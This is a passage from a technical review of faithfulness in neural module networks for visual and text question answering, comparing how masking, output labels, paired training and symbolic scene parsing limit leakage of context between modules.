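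Most of the improvement in the scores averaged over examples is in find, which rises from 0.12 to 0.31 with either alternative, and in filter, which rises from 0.20 to 0.32 with Sum-count and 0.29 with Graph-count. Subramanian and colleagues expected an expressive count module to take over the work of find and filter. Under Graph-count, with-relation stays at 0.37 and relocate falls from 0.27 to 0.19.

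An F1 of 0.28 is still less than a third of the possible 0.89. Sum-count and Graph-count block leakage only through the count module, while find and filter still read contextualized words and boxes. Sum-count removes both the trainable weights and the visual features, so the comparison does not show which matters more. The significance test that Subramanian and colleagues describe for images compares Layer-count with a network that adds decontextualized inputs and pretraining to Graph-count, so it does not isolate the effect of the counting module.

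### Shortcuts, missing steps and labels

Subramanian and colleagues trained five versions of the text network, varying the set of modules and the training signal. Two versions had to learn their programs from the answers alone, and the other three had programs for 4,000 training questions. Answer F1 measures how well the predicted answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text network | Program supervision | Answer F1 | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
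|---|---|---|---|
| With extract-answer | No | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Without extract-answer | No | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Without labels for module outputs | Yes | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Without sorting and comparison modules | Yes | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| With labels for module outputs | Yes | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Removing extract-answer, the module that bypasses the other steps, lowers answer F1 by 2.7 points but improves the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better). The score improves for every type of module in the results, and most for the find module, from 13.3 to 8.1.

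Removing the shortcut could have made the remaining modules worse at their jobs. Gupta, Lin and colleagues had found that this happens when no module can express the reasoning a question needs, because training changes the available modules to attempt it anyway, so they trained only on questions their modules could handle. On the 215 annotated questions, however, the modules did their jobs better without the shortcut. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement comes from less hidden reasoning in the encoder and how much from extra practice for the other modules.

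When a module is missing, another module can also learn to do its work. The program for the longest touchdown is find-max-num(find[touchdown]). Without find-max-num, the program is just find[touchdown], and end-task supervision rewards find for returning the longest touchdown instead of all of them. To do this only for questions that ask for the longest touchdown, find has to respond to the word "longest", which is not part of its declared input but can leak in through BERT's contextualized vectors.

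Subramanian and colleagues trained a network without sorting and comparison modules and wrote that its faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4", but they did not name the network they compared it with. Lower scores are better, so the statement cannot refer to the network that scored 11.2 and fits only the one trained with labels for module outputs, which scored 6.5 and had an answer F1 of 65.7. The reduced network was presumably trained with the same labels. If so, removing the modules lowered answer F1 by 1.9 points and raised the faithfulness score by 1.9. Most of the increase is in find, which rises from 7.6 to 9.6, and in find-num and find-date, which look up the numbers and dates that belong to the selected events and whose average rises from 7.6 to 10.6. In one passage with touchdown runs of three yards and two yards, find[touchdown run] missed the shorter one.

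Even with the sorting module kept, find may still do the sorting itself. Gupta, Singh and colleagues found that their baseline's find module directly selected the longest or shortest field goal, even though find-max-num or find-min-num came next in the program. The next module then receives a single candidate and has nothing to sort, just as filter has nothing to do in the three-car example.

Labels for module outputs directly counteract this collapse. Gupta, Lin and colleagues give the example "how many yards was the shortest goal?" The answer gives feedback only about the shortest goal, so it doesn't train the network to find the lengths of the others. They generated labels with a simple rule. For a question about touchdowns, the rule finds each occurrence of the word "touchdown" in the passage and treats the nearest number as a correct output of find-num. The labels are noisy and cover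 only 5% of their training questions, but they include the touchdowns that the answer leaves out.

Subramanian and colleagues found that such labels improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5. The rules label only find-num and find-date, but find improved from 13.7 to 7.6 and filter from 16.9 to 10.7. This may be because find-num looks up numbers for whichever parts of the passage the previous module selected, so the easiest way for it to return the length of every touchdown is for find to select every touchdown first.

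Answer F1 rose by only 0.4 points. Gupta, Lin and colleagues had found a similarly small gain, from 76.3 to 77.4, on their own questions. The labels hardly seem worth adding if they are judged by the answers.

The difference can appear when the test questions are unlike the training questions. Subramanian and colleagues trained the text network on DROP questions about maxima and greater-than comparisons and tested it on minima and less-than comparisons, with gold programs throughout. Training with labels for module outputs raised answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. This gain may not be due to faithfulness itself, because the labels also gave the network information that the answers did not contain. On three similar splits of NLVR2, including one with longer programs in testing than in training, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

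### What a low score can mean

Module-wise faithfulness measures how wrong an output is, and leakage is only one possible cause of error. Average F1 was 0.71 for find[dogs] but lower for rarer objects, at 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A find module that has barely learned what a safety pin looks like will fail regardless of the rest of the sentence, so it could pass the swap test and still score close to zero.

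Some objects, such as water and grass, are also hard to enclose in a box, so annotators and the detector may reasonably disagree about where they end. Small objects are a problem too, because shifting a box by a few pixels changes its overlap with another box more when both are small. Annotators' boxes for relocate cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for find and filter, which may be one reason relocate scores so low.

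Under the 0.5 threshold, a module that selects a box whose overlap with the annotated box is 0.43 loses precision for the wrong selection and recall for the missed object. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalizing selected boxes that had any overlap with an annotated box, Graph-count's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.38 with no change to the network. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), which trains module networks on intermediate labels, describes a different matching rule. It pairs each correct box with the one detector box that overlaps it most, so a second good box around the same object would not match.

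The gold programs have flaws too. The program for "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended" looks for the brown dog twice, then uses with-relation to connect the dog to its own tongue, though a simpler program would do. Subramanian and colleagues point out that such programs make learning harder because they use modules in degenerate ways.

A module may do something useful that does not match its name. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* describes how Liu and colleagues checked a network that outlines objects in an image. They applied its last module, which draws the outline, to the output of each earlier module to see what that module had selected. Most modules did their assigned jobs, but one had become a preprocessing step for the others.

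The cutoff for selecting a box can also hide a leak. If the word "red" lowers the probability find[car] assigns to a blue car from 0.95 to 0.55, the car still counts as selected and F1 stays the same.

To attribute a low score to leakage, a researcher has to change the suspected path and keep everything else fixed. The comparison of counting modules comes close to doing this. All three networks use the same detector, annotations and gold programs, so rare objects and badly drawn boxes are unlikely to explain why Layer-count scores so much lower than the other two.

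Even a perfect score would not show that later modules use the output. In a Layer-count network, find could locate every dog while count relied on the visual features instead. Some newer evaluations of models that produce or edit images while reasoning score this separately. *See2Think* (2026) measures feedback uptake, meaning whether later reasoning uses information that is actually present in an intermediate image. *CodeV* (2025) uses a simpler check on models that crop an image to look more closely. GPT-4o judges whether each crop contains the object the question asks about, and the score is the share of correct answers with at least one such crop. This check needs no hand-drawn boxes, but a crop can show the right object without influencing the answer.

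## Removing context from module inputs

LXMERT mixes information from all the words of a sentence before any module runs, so a find module that gets its word from LXMERT also gets some information from the rest of the sentence. Subramanian and colleagues tried to prevent this in their visual network by changing what goes into the encoder, so that each module gets a decontextualized input, meaning one computed only from the words assigned to that module.

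### Masking before the encoder

Take the sentence "There are two red cars", whose program counts the output of filter[red](find[cars]) and compares the count with two. Building the input for find[cars] takes four steps:

1. Read off which words the utterance attention assigns to find, in this case "cars".
2. Set the vectors of all the other words to zero.
3. Run LXMERT on the image and what is left of the sentence.
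4. Pass the result to find.

The input for filter[red] comes from a separate run in which only "red" is left.

Words have to be zeroed out before the encoder runs. The contextualized network already did the equivalent of zeroing them out afterwards, since its utterance attention gave "cars" a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0. This discards the vector for "red" but keeps the vector for "cars", which LXMERT computed from a sentence containing "red". Zeroing out "red" first prevents LXMERT from mixing it into the vector for "cars".

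A find module that receives only "cars" and the image should pass the swap test by construction, because its input is the same for "two red cars" and "two blue cars". Reusing the module in sentences about all the cars can then correct a version that picks out only the red ones, provided the training data include such sentences.

The box vectors need the same treatment as the word vectors. Subramanian and colleagues write that LXMERT computes "the input to the module" from the remaining tokens. This suggests that the box vectors also come from the masked run, though they don't mention the boxes separately.

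A zero vector also differs slightly from a missing word. In a Transformer, a zeroed token still takes a share of the attention unless the encoder skips it. If all tokens scored equally, "cars" would get a fifth of the attention in a five-token sentence and a fifteenth in a fifteen-token one, so find could detect the sentence's length. Length is a weak clue to the removed context, but adding an adjective does make a sentence longer. The paper does not specify whether the encoder skips the zeroed tokens.

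The plain word embeddings that Hu and colleagues used in 2017 also carry no context, but a weighted sum of them ignores word order, so with equal weights "dog house" and "house dog" give a module the same vector. Running the encoder on the assigned words lets those words affect one another and relates them to the image as LXMERT learned to do during its own training.

Masking takes more computation than the contextualized network, which needs only one LXMERT run per example. Masking needs one run for each different set of assigned words. For "All the dogs are black" that means two runs, one for "dogs" and one for "black", and each has to process the image boxes again. Subramanian and colleagues give no running times or memory figures for masking. The only resource limit in their appendix is a cap of 13 modules per training program, which they attribute to memory and apply to the visual training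 data in general. A system might avoid some of the extra computation by storing the output of find[dogs] for an image and reusing it for other questions about that image, since the output no longer depends on the rest of the sentence.

Masking also needs a definite list of words for each module. The visual network had one because crowdworkers had marked the words for each step. When a network learns its own utterance attention, the weights are never exactly zero, so its designers would have to choose a cutoff. A bad cutoff would either let "red" back in or delete a word the module needs. This may be partly why Subramanian and colleagues applied masking only to the visual network, although they don't explain the choice. Their text network still uses contextualized vectors.

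### What masking changed on NLVR2

The experiment compared networks with and without masking, each with and without pretraining on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs with annotated programs. For pretraining, Subramanian and colleagues used only questions that the find and filter modules can handle, such as "Are there any red cars?", and trained on both the answers and labels for the individual boxes. They labeled a proposed box positive if its intersection over union with an annotated object was above 0.75 and negative if it was below 0.25. The later training on NLVR2 used only the answers.

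All four networks below use Graph-count, the counting module that has no access to visual features. The faithfulness scores are averages over examples.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of find | F1 of filter | F1 of relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Masking | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
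| Pretraining | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Masking and pretraining | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Masking alone raises F1 by 0.05 and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. When added to pretraining, it raises F1 by 0.11 and lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. Together, the two changes raise F1 by 0.19, which is more than the sum of their separate gains (0.05 from masking and 0.08 from pretraining).

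One possible reason is that masking helps the modules keep what they learn in pretraining on GQA. A find module might learn from the GQA labels to mark every car, then drift back to marking only the red ones during training on NLVR2. With masking, it can't respond to "red", so it is less likely to drift. Another possible reason is that LXMERT learned from full sentences, so a single word surrounded by zeros is an unfamiliar input, and the GQA questions give the network practice with it. Scoring the modules right after GQA pretraining and again after NLVR2 would help to separate these explanations. If the contextualized find module started out as faithful as the masked one and then got worse, that would favor drift.

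The size of the gain depends on how one scores the boxes, but masking comes out ahead under all four rules in the paper:

| Scoring rule | F1 gain without pretraining | F1 gain with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over examples | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Averaged over module uses | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Near misses not penalized in precision | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Without pretraining, recall rises from 0.39 to 0.51, as one would expect if the find module has stopped rejecting objects because of words that belong to later steps. Precision falls from 0.37 to 0.29, but the drop may be less serious than it looks. When all boxes are pooled, precision goes from 0.20 to 0.21 instead. The averaged figure gives an example with one selected box as much weight as an example with twenty, and it also depends heavily on how the scoring treats a module that selects nothing. If an empty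 selection counts as perfectly precise, a module that goes from selecting nothing to selecting mostly correct boxes will lose precision. The paper doesn't state its rule for this case.

Without pretraining, masking lowers the score of relocate, the module that moves from one object to another, under three of the four rules. Subramanian and colleagues list "tongue", "spots" and "top of" among the things relocate has to look for. In their appendix, where the module is called project, its formula starts by running find on the module's own words. Find can do little with "top of" alone, but given the full sentence, LXMERT could have added what the top belongs to. That would explain the drop, but nobody has tested it. With pretraining, masking does not lower relocate's score under any of the rules.

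The llama picture shows the intended effect most directly. The contextualized find[llamas] selected none of the animals, apparently because of the word "eating", while the network with masked inputs selected the right boxes. But the two networks were trained separately, so the picture doesn't show that "eating" caused the failure. Deleting "eating" from the sentence and rerunning the contextualized network would have been a better test.

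The statistical support for these results is limited. Subramanian and colleagues report p < 0.001 only for the comparison with the Layer-count network, which doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Their test randomly swaps the two networks' scores on each example, repeats this 100,000 times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. This accounts for chance in the choice of examples but not in training. The paper reports only one score per network, so a gain of 0.05 could plausibly shrink or vanish with another random seed. The accuracy losses are also uncertain. If the scores come from the 5,772 development examples with programs, each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a loss of 0.9 points could be noise, while a loss of 2.3 probably isn't.

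Even with both changes, F1 is 0.47, while the maximum possible with the detector's boxes is 0.89. Masking removes most of a module's access to the words of other steps, so the remaining errors must mostly have other causes, such as objects the module has barely learned to recognize.

### Faithful modules and new kinds of questions

In theory, faithful modules should generalize better. If find[dogs] returns all the dogs in every program, it should still do so in a program the network has never run. A find module whose output depends on the rest of the sentence may not.

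Subramanian and colleagues tested this with three splits of NLVR2:

- Training programs had a length of at most 7, and test programs were longer.
- Training programs contained at most one filter module, and test programs at least two.
- No training program contained both filter and with-relation, and every test program did.

The paper tested the Layer-count, Sum-count and Graph-count networks with both masking and pretraining. Layer-count, the least faithful, tended to do best, but the paper gives no scores for these tests, so the size of the differences is unclear.

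This result is some evidence against the theory, but an F1 of 0.47 is far from faithful, and small errors compound in a long program. The filter module multiplies its own score by the probability it receives, so if find gives the right box a probability of 0.8 and each filter scores it at 0.8, the probability falls to 0.64 after one filter and 0.51 after two. The Layer-count network may avoid this problem by relying little on its program, since its counting module can read box vectors that don't get worse as the program gets longer.

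On DROP, labels for module outputs raised answer F1 on new kinds of questions from 32.3 to 78.3. This gain isn't evidence for masking either, because the text network didn't use masking.

Other work suggests that generalization depends on more than the words a module receives. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) found that the degree of modularity, especially in the image encoder, had a large influence on generalization in three visual question answering datasets. Masking changes the input to LXMERT, but all the modules still share LXMERT as their encoder. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) studies a different kind of system and argues for a link between faithful reasoning steps and performance on unfamiliar data. Rahman et al. prompt models to write out their reasoning and check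 the steps against what is visible, including after the visual evidence changes. Faithfulness can predict generalization without causing it, so their claim is compatible with the NLVR2 result.

### Words that need their context

Some words mean little by themselves. In "One dog is standing and the other one is lying down", a module that receives only "the other one" can't tell that it should look for a dog, or which dog to exclude. NLVR2 contains such cases. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018), which introduced NLVR2, lists coreference among the phenomena in the dataset's sentences. Coreference means two expressions refer to the same thing, as a pronoun and an earlier noun often do.

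A program can supply this context without giving a module the whole sentence. The gold program for the brown dog "with its tongue extended" has no module for the word "its", because relocate[tongue] receives the dog as the output of an earlier module. That output is part of relocate's declared input, so no leak is necessary.

However, somebody has to work out what "its" refers to before the program runs. In NLVR2, the crowdworkers who broke the sentences into steps did this. The accuracy scores therefore understate the drawbacks of masking, because a network that wrote its own programs would sometimes get the reference wrong, and a masked module could not recover from the mistake.

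A designer can also resolve references in a separate step. In conversations about an image, a question may refer to something mentioned several turns earlier. *Visual Coreference Resolution in Visual Dialog using Neural Module Networks* (2018) adds a module that links these references to things in the image. The module needs access to the earlier conversation, but this isn't leakage because resolving references is the module's stated purpose. A person reading the trace can also check which object the module chose.

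Adjectives are harder. *Mind the Context* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "dark", which may describe a black cube in "the dark thing that is hardly visible" but a red one in "the dark thing among the red cubes". If an earlier step has found the red cubes, filter[dark] receives them as its input and could in principle pick the darkest. But the filter module in the 2020 network scores each box separately, so it can't compare the selected cubes with each other. Giving the module more words might fix this but would reopen the leak. A filter formula that compares the selected boxes might also fix it, without reopening the leak.

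### The case for adding context

Akula and colleagues did the opposite of Subramanian and colleagues and gave modules more of the sentence. Their task was to find the object or objects that an expression refers to, mainly in CLEVR-Ref+, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes. Their starting network has 15 modules that receive only their own words.

| Network | Accuracy on the full test set (%) | Accuracy on expressions for a single object (%) |
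|---|---|---|
| Own words only | 78.31 | 51.57 |
| Own words and the whole expression | 77.01 | 51.45 |
| Own words and neighboring words from annotations | 80.02 | 54.76 |
| Own words and context selected by a learned memory | 83.05 | 60.04 |
| Own words only, with curriculum training | 80.32 | 56.91 |

Giving modules the whole expression didn't help, and Akula and colleagues suggest that the modules had trouble locating the relevant part. Giving each module the words assigned to the modules directly before it in the program did help. For example, filter[metallic] might also get "cubical" and "large". The extra words come only from earlier steps, so the first module in a chain gets none. In the three-car example, find[car] would still not receive "red", but filter[red] would receive "car", so filter could repeat find's work while find couldn't do filter's work in advance.

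The most accurate network lacks this protection because each of its modules reads the entire expression and uses a memory component to select the useful parts. It also generalized better on CLOSURE, a set of questions that combine familiar constructions in new ways, scoring 71.22% compared with 59.68% for the network without context. (Akula and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points over Vector-NMN, the best earlier module network, but the scores they list differ by 7.1.) In *Robust Visual Reasoning via Language Guided Neural Module Networks*, Akula, Jampani and colleagues also blame missing context for module networks' failures on phrases that combine known concepts, such as "yellow sphere to the left".

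Context may not account for all of the improvement. Curriculum training, which orders the training examples by difficulty, brought the network without context slightly above the one with annotated neighboring words. On NLVR2, adding the memory to another network raised accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8%, which is still close to chance on a true-or-false task.

None of this contradicts the faithfulness result, because Akula and colleagues scored only the final choice of objects. The two papers agree on accuracy, since removing context lowered it and adding selected context raised it. They differ on what a module should do. Akula and colleagues show a filter[metallic] module that highlights all the metallic objects in a scene and treat this as a failure to use context. But highlighting all of them is correct if the module comes first in its program. If it comes after a filter for spheres, it should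 keep only the metallic spheres, but it can get that restriction from the previous module's output without access to the word "sphere".

A brief literature search through 2026 found no replications or extensions of the masking procedure and no reports of failed attempts, though it may have missed some. Recent work on faithful visual reasoning has mostly moved to models that write out their own steps. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), for example, found that such models largely ignore the visual information they include in their reasoning. It proposes training them to include enough visual information to support the correct answer and nothing redundant. Masking has a similar goal, but it removes the other words before the module can use them, whereas training only encourages a model to meet the goal.

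## Other ways to restrict what each step can use

Masking deletes words before an encoder can mix them into a module's input. Researchers have also tried building the meaning of a phrase only from the words inside it, training modules to give the same output when the rest of the question changes, and processing the image before using the question.

### Building meaning from the bottom up

*Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced Grounded Latent Trees (GLT). The network works on spans, which are runs of neighboring words in the question. Each span gets a vector h that represents its meaning and a list d that gives, for each object in the image, the probability that the span refers to it. Both h and d depend only on the shorter spans inside that span.

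A single word gets its plain embedding as h, and the network compares this embedding with each object's features to get d. For a longer span from word i to word j, the network considers every point k where it could cut the span in two:

h_ij = Σₖ αₖ f(h_ik, h_kj)
d_ij = g(d_left, d_right, h_ij)

Here f and g are learned functions, the weights αₖ add up to one, and d_left and d_right are the lists for the two halves, averaged over the cuts using the weights αₖ. If one cut in each span gets nearly all the weight, the cuts form a tree. The network learns these trees from the answers alone. The function g combines four operations: keeping one half's list, intersecting the two lists, taking their union, and applying a general-purpose operation called VISUAL, which also takes the object features as input.

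In the three-car example, "red" gives (1, 0, 0), "cars" gives (1, 1, 1), and intersecting the two lists gives (1, 0, 0) for "red cars". The list for "cars" can't depend on "red", so it passes the swap test by construction. Bogin and colleagues made one exception, for questions with two sentences, where a word such as "its" can reuse the objects from the first sentence.

The opposite shortcut is still possible. The vector for "red cars" encodes both words, so VISUAL could find the red cars from the object features even if the list for "cars" were wrong. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee correct lists further down the tree. This shortcut isn't leakage, though, because both words belong to the longer span.

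Bogin and colleagues first tested the recursion on arithmetic expressions of up to eight numbers joined by plus and times signs. In the hard version, they fixed the operators at three positions during training and switched all three in testing. GLT answered 98.4% correctly and a Transformer 2.9%, although both scored about 100% when the test used familiar sequences of operators. These expressions have no image, so the answer comes only from h_0n, the vector for the whole expression. The result is therefore evidence for the way GLT combines vectors, but it doesn't involve the object lists.

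The visual test was CLOSURE (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019), which puts phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" into contexts where CLEVR never uses them. After training on CLEVR, GLT scored 96.1%, compared with 72.4% for MAC, a network without modules that also learns from answers alone. Vector-NMN, Bahdanau and colleagues' module network, scored 71.3% with programs it predicted itself and 94.4% with gold programs. Its modules receive their function's name instead of the question's words, so they too are isolated from the rest of the question. Much of GLT's advantage over Vector-NMN may therefore come from not having to predict a program.

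Bogin and colleagues also changed parts of GLT, with these results on the development sets:

| Version of GLT | CLEVR (%) | CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 99.1 | 96.1 ± 2.7 |
| Words contextualized before the recursion | 98.9 | 87.5 ± 12.1 |
| Span vectors from an LSTM instead of the recursion | 97.7 | 83.5 ± 0.5 |
| VISUAL as the only operation | 99.0 | 83.8 ± 1.8 |

The second row tests the effect of context directly. Letting the words exchange information first lowers the CLOSURE average by 8.6 points, but scores vary so much between runs that some runs probably did about as well as the full network. If each average comes from four runs, as on the test set, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. The LSTM version has a larger and steadier drop, even though its LSTM reads only the words inside each span. So keeping other words out doesn't seem to be enough,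 and combining vectors step by step seems to matter at least as much.

### What the answer layer can still use

GLT computes its answer scores as

W₁h_0n + W₂ Σₒ dₒvₒ,

where dₒ is the probability that the whole question refers to object o, vₒ is that object's vector, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The formula closely resembles that of the 2016 module network, which added a vector for the whole question to the output of the last module.

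The first term is the same for every image, so it can encode a guess such as "most bears are brown". The network also legitimately needs this term, because "What color is the cube?" and "What size is the cube?" may select the same cube, in which case only h_0n indicates which property the answer layer should report. But h_0n can contain much more than the word "color". In the arithmetic test, it held enough information to give the result of an eight-number calculation.

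The second term is only a loose restriction because, before GLT processes the question, a self-attention layer adds information about the other objects to each object's vector. The vector for a selected cube might therefore carry the color of the sphere next to it, and the answer could be right even if the network selected the wrong object. However, these vectors contain nothing from the question, unlike the LXMERT box vectors in the NLVR2 network.

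Bogin and colleagues acknowledge that GLT can "fall back" on the answer layer when the lists don't represent the reasoning. For example, comparing the number of cubes and spheres requires two numbers, but GLT's lists represent only objects. None of their ablations restricts what the answer layer receives, so it's unclear how often this happens. A simple test would be to replace h_0n with the embedding of "color" or "size" in questions about those properties.

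The object lists are mostly accurate. For CLEVR and CLOSURE, Bogin and colleagues used rules to derive phrases that any valid tree must contain, such as "the shiny tiny sphere", and the objects each phrase refers to. GLT's trees contained 83.1% of these phrases on CLEVR and 81.6% on CLOSURE. For the phrases they contained, the average F1 of the selected objects was 95.9 and 94.7 out of 100, respectively. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.47 that masking and pretraining reached on NLVR2, which has photographs instead of rendered scenes. Bogin and colleagues also trained their object detector on 5,000 annotated CLEVR scenes.

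The trees helped people predict errors on CLOSURE. Participants who saw the question, the image and the correct answer predicted whether GLT would be right 58.1% of the time, and those who also saw the tree did so 82.5% of the time. On CLEVR the tree made almost no difference (61.4% and 62.5%), because most errors there happened inside VISUAL, which the tree doesn't show. The study had only 20 participants, who each judged four questions per dataset.

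The recursion's running time and memory grow with the cube of the question's length, so Bogin and colleagues deleted words such as "the" and "is" to cut the longest questions from 43 tokens to 25. Some questions also don't divide neatly into phrases. For example, "What is the most common shape?" requires grouping and counting, but no phrase in it refers to the groups. On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, GLT scored 76.2% and MAC 81.5%.

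### Training for consistent outputs

Gupta, Singh and colleagues left BERT's contextualized vectors in place and changed the training objective instead. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both contain the step find[field goal], and for the same passage this step should return the same field goals. BERT gives find a different vector for "field goal" in each question, so the outputs can differ. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for the difference:

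D = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

where p and q are the two outputs and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. D is zero only if the outputs are identical. In effect, this uses the swap test as a training loss.

Suppose a passage mentions three field goals. If find returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) in a question about the longest and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) in a question about the shortest, D is 8.9. D is 0 if find gives each field goal a weight of 1/3 in both questions, but it is also 0 if find picks the longest in both. The answers have to rule this out, because a network that finds only the longest field goal will get the question about the shortest one wrong. The paired questions therefore need answers that depend on different field goals.

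An experiment on a subset of DROP shows how much the choice of pairs matters:

| Question types with pairs | Answer F1, longest or shortest | Answer F1, counting | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

When only "longest" and counting questions have pairs, the modules remain almost as unfaithful as before. Gupta and colleagues explain that the find module can still return the longest field goal for both questions in a pair.

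Gupta and colleagues generated many of the partner questions from templates, such as "What were the field goals?" These questions need no answers, because the penalty compares only the outputs of find. They also found pairs already in the dataset and generated more with a question-writing model. With all the pairs, answer F1 on the main test set rose from 70.3 to 73.5, and the faithfulness score, where lower is better, fell from 46.3 to 13.0. The score for find fell from 14.3 to 4.4 and the score for filter from 21.0 to 5.7, although the penalty applied only to find. The score for project, the module that other text networks call relocate, got slightly worse, rising from 0.9 to 1.4.

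Paired training discourages a module from using outside words but doesn't prevent it. However, the module can still use context to work out what "it" refers to, and the method adds no computation when the network answers a question. Answer F1 rose with paired training, whereas masking lowered accuracy on NLVR2.

Someone must still decide which steps should have the same output. Gupta and colleagues required a similarity score above a threshold and the same named entities, so that "Jay Feely's field goal" would not count as equivalent to "Janikowski's field goal". A wrong pair would train `find` to ignore a difference that matters.

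### Parsing the scene without the question

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) separated perception from language completely. Its system, NS-VQA, first turns the image into a table with one row per object, listing its shape, size, color, material and position. A second network translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python functions run the program on the table.

In the three-car example, a system of this type would list all three cars and their colors before it used the question. The function for find[car] would return every row labeled "car", and the word "red" could not change those labels, so the question could not leak into perception. The functions also have no weights, so end-task supervision can't train one to do another's work, and find and filter can't collapse into one step.

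The network that writes the program still reads the whole question, and most of its training rewards only correct answers, so it could write a wrong program that happens to give the right answer. Yi and colleagues saw this in IEP, an earlier module network, which recovered only half the correct programs after training on 9,000 annotated examples. NS-VQA recovered 88% with 500 annotated programs and almost all with 9,000.

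NS-VQA needs a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 rendered images with labeled objects and wrote the functions by hand. With 270 annotated programs to start from, the system scored 99.8% on CLEVR, but with 90 it scored 74.4%. The system also can't answer a question about a property the table doesn't list, such as whether a car has a dent. Listing the properties is manageable for CLEVR, whose objects have three shapes, two materials and eight colors, but much harder for photographs. A program can avoid a fixed table by calling a general vision-language model at each step.

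Information can still leak within the perception step. CLEVR-CoGenT has a training set in which cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and a test set that swaps the colors. NS-VQA scored 99.8% with the training colors and 63.9% with the swapped ones. FiLM, a network without modules, scored 78.8% with the swapped colors. Yi and colleagues traced NS-VQA's failure to its scene parser, which had learned to recognize shapes by their color.

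They then trained a separate shape classifier on grayscale images, and accuracy with the swapped colors rose to 98.4%. This masks the color before the classifier can use it. It worked because the designers knew color was the misleading cue and the classifier didn't need it to tell cubes from cylinders. The same change would remove useful evidence from a classifier that had to tell lemons from limes.

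### Isolation and generalization

More separation doesn't always help. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix varied how many separate sets of weights a module network has. All steps can share one image encoder, color steps can share one and shape steps another, or "red" and "green" can each have their own. All the networks used gold programs. Separate weights isolate steps differently from masking, since a separate shape encoder still has access to color.

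Encoders for groups of related steps generalized best to images of digits with new combinations of color, size, brightness and category. In the appendices to *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, a separate encoder for every step did worse than the grouped encoders but better than a single shared one. Training on ten times as many examples, with the same combinations of attributes, didn't improve generalization, so too little training data per encoder doesn't seem to explain why separate encoders did worse than grouped ones.

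D'Amario and colleagues also gave Vector-NMN grouped encoders. On CLEVR-CoGenT, accuracy with the swapped colors rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy with the familiar colors fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two shapes were equal. In a pilot experiment on CLOSURE, which tests new programs instead of new color combinations, grouped encoders appeared to make generalization worse.

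The size of what modules pass to one another may also matter. Bahdanau and colleagues found that an older network, Tensor-NMN, often failed on CLOSURE even with gold programs. They suspected that the large arrays passed between its modules were the cause, so they designed Vector-NMN to pass short vectors, and it worked much better. However, every module in Vector-NMN can also read the image features directly, while in Tensor-NMN only the first step can. The improvement may therefore come partly from this extra access to the image as well as from the shorter vectors. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, report large gains on two tests of following written commands after separating perception from navigation, but they also added training data.

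Paired training provides better evidence that consistent modules help with new programs. Gupta and colleagues withheld some types of program from training and ran the tests with gold programs. Answer F1 rose from 42.1 to 54.7 on complex arithmetic questions and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that require filtering events before finding the largest or smallest. The pairs didn't specify what any module should return, unlike the labels for module outputs that Subramanian and colleagues used on DROP. But the test sets were small, and the extra questions may have helped in ways other than making modules consistent.

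On NLVR2, by contrast, the least faithful network tended to generalize best. The results probably differ because GLT selects nearly all the right objects in CLEVR's rendered scenes, so new combinations of steps can build on reliable parts. Even the most faithful NLVR2 network lacked such parts. But GLT's answer layer also receives visual features, as did the counting module of the least faithful NLVR2 network, so some of GLT's success on CLOSURE may depend on its access to those features.

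## General vision-language models used as modules

Systems that appeared in 2022 and 2023 replaced NS-VQA's fixed scene table with calls to large pretrained vision models, which recognize a much wider range of things. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, gave Codex, a language model trained on code, a question and a list of Python functions, but no image. Codex writes a short program, and the Python interpreter runs it on the image. Four of the functions matter most here:

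- `find` sends a noun phrase to an object detector and returns a crop of the image for each match.
- `verify_property` checks whether the object in a crop has a property, such as being red.
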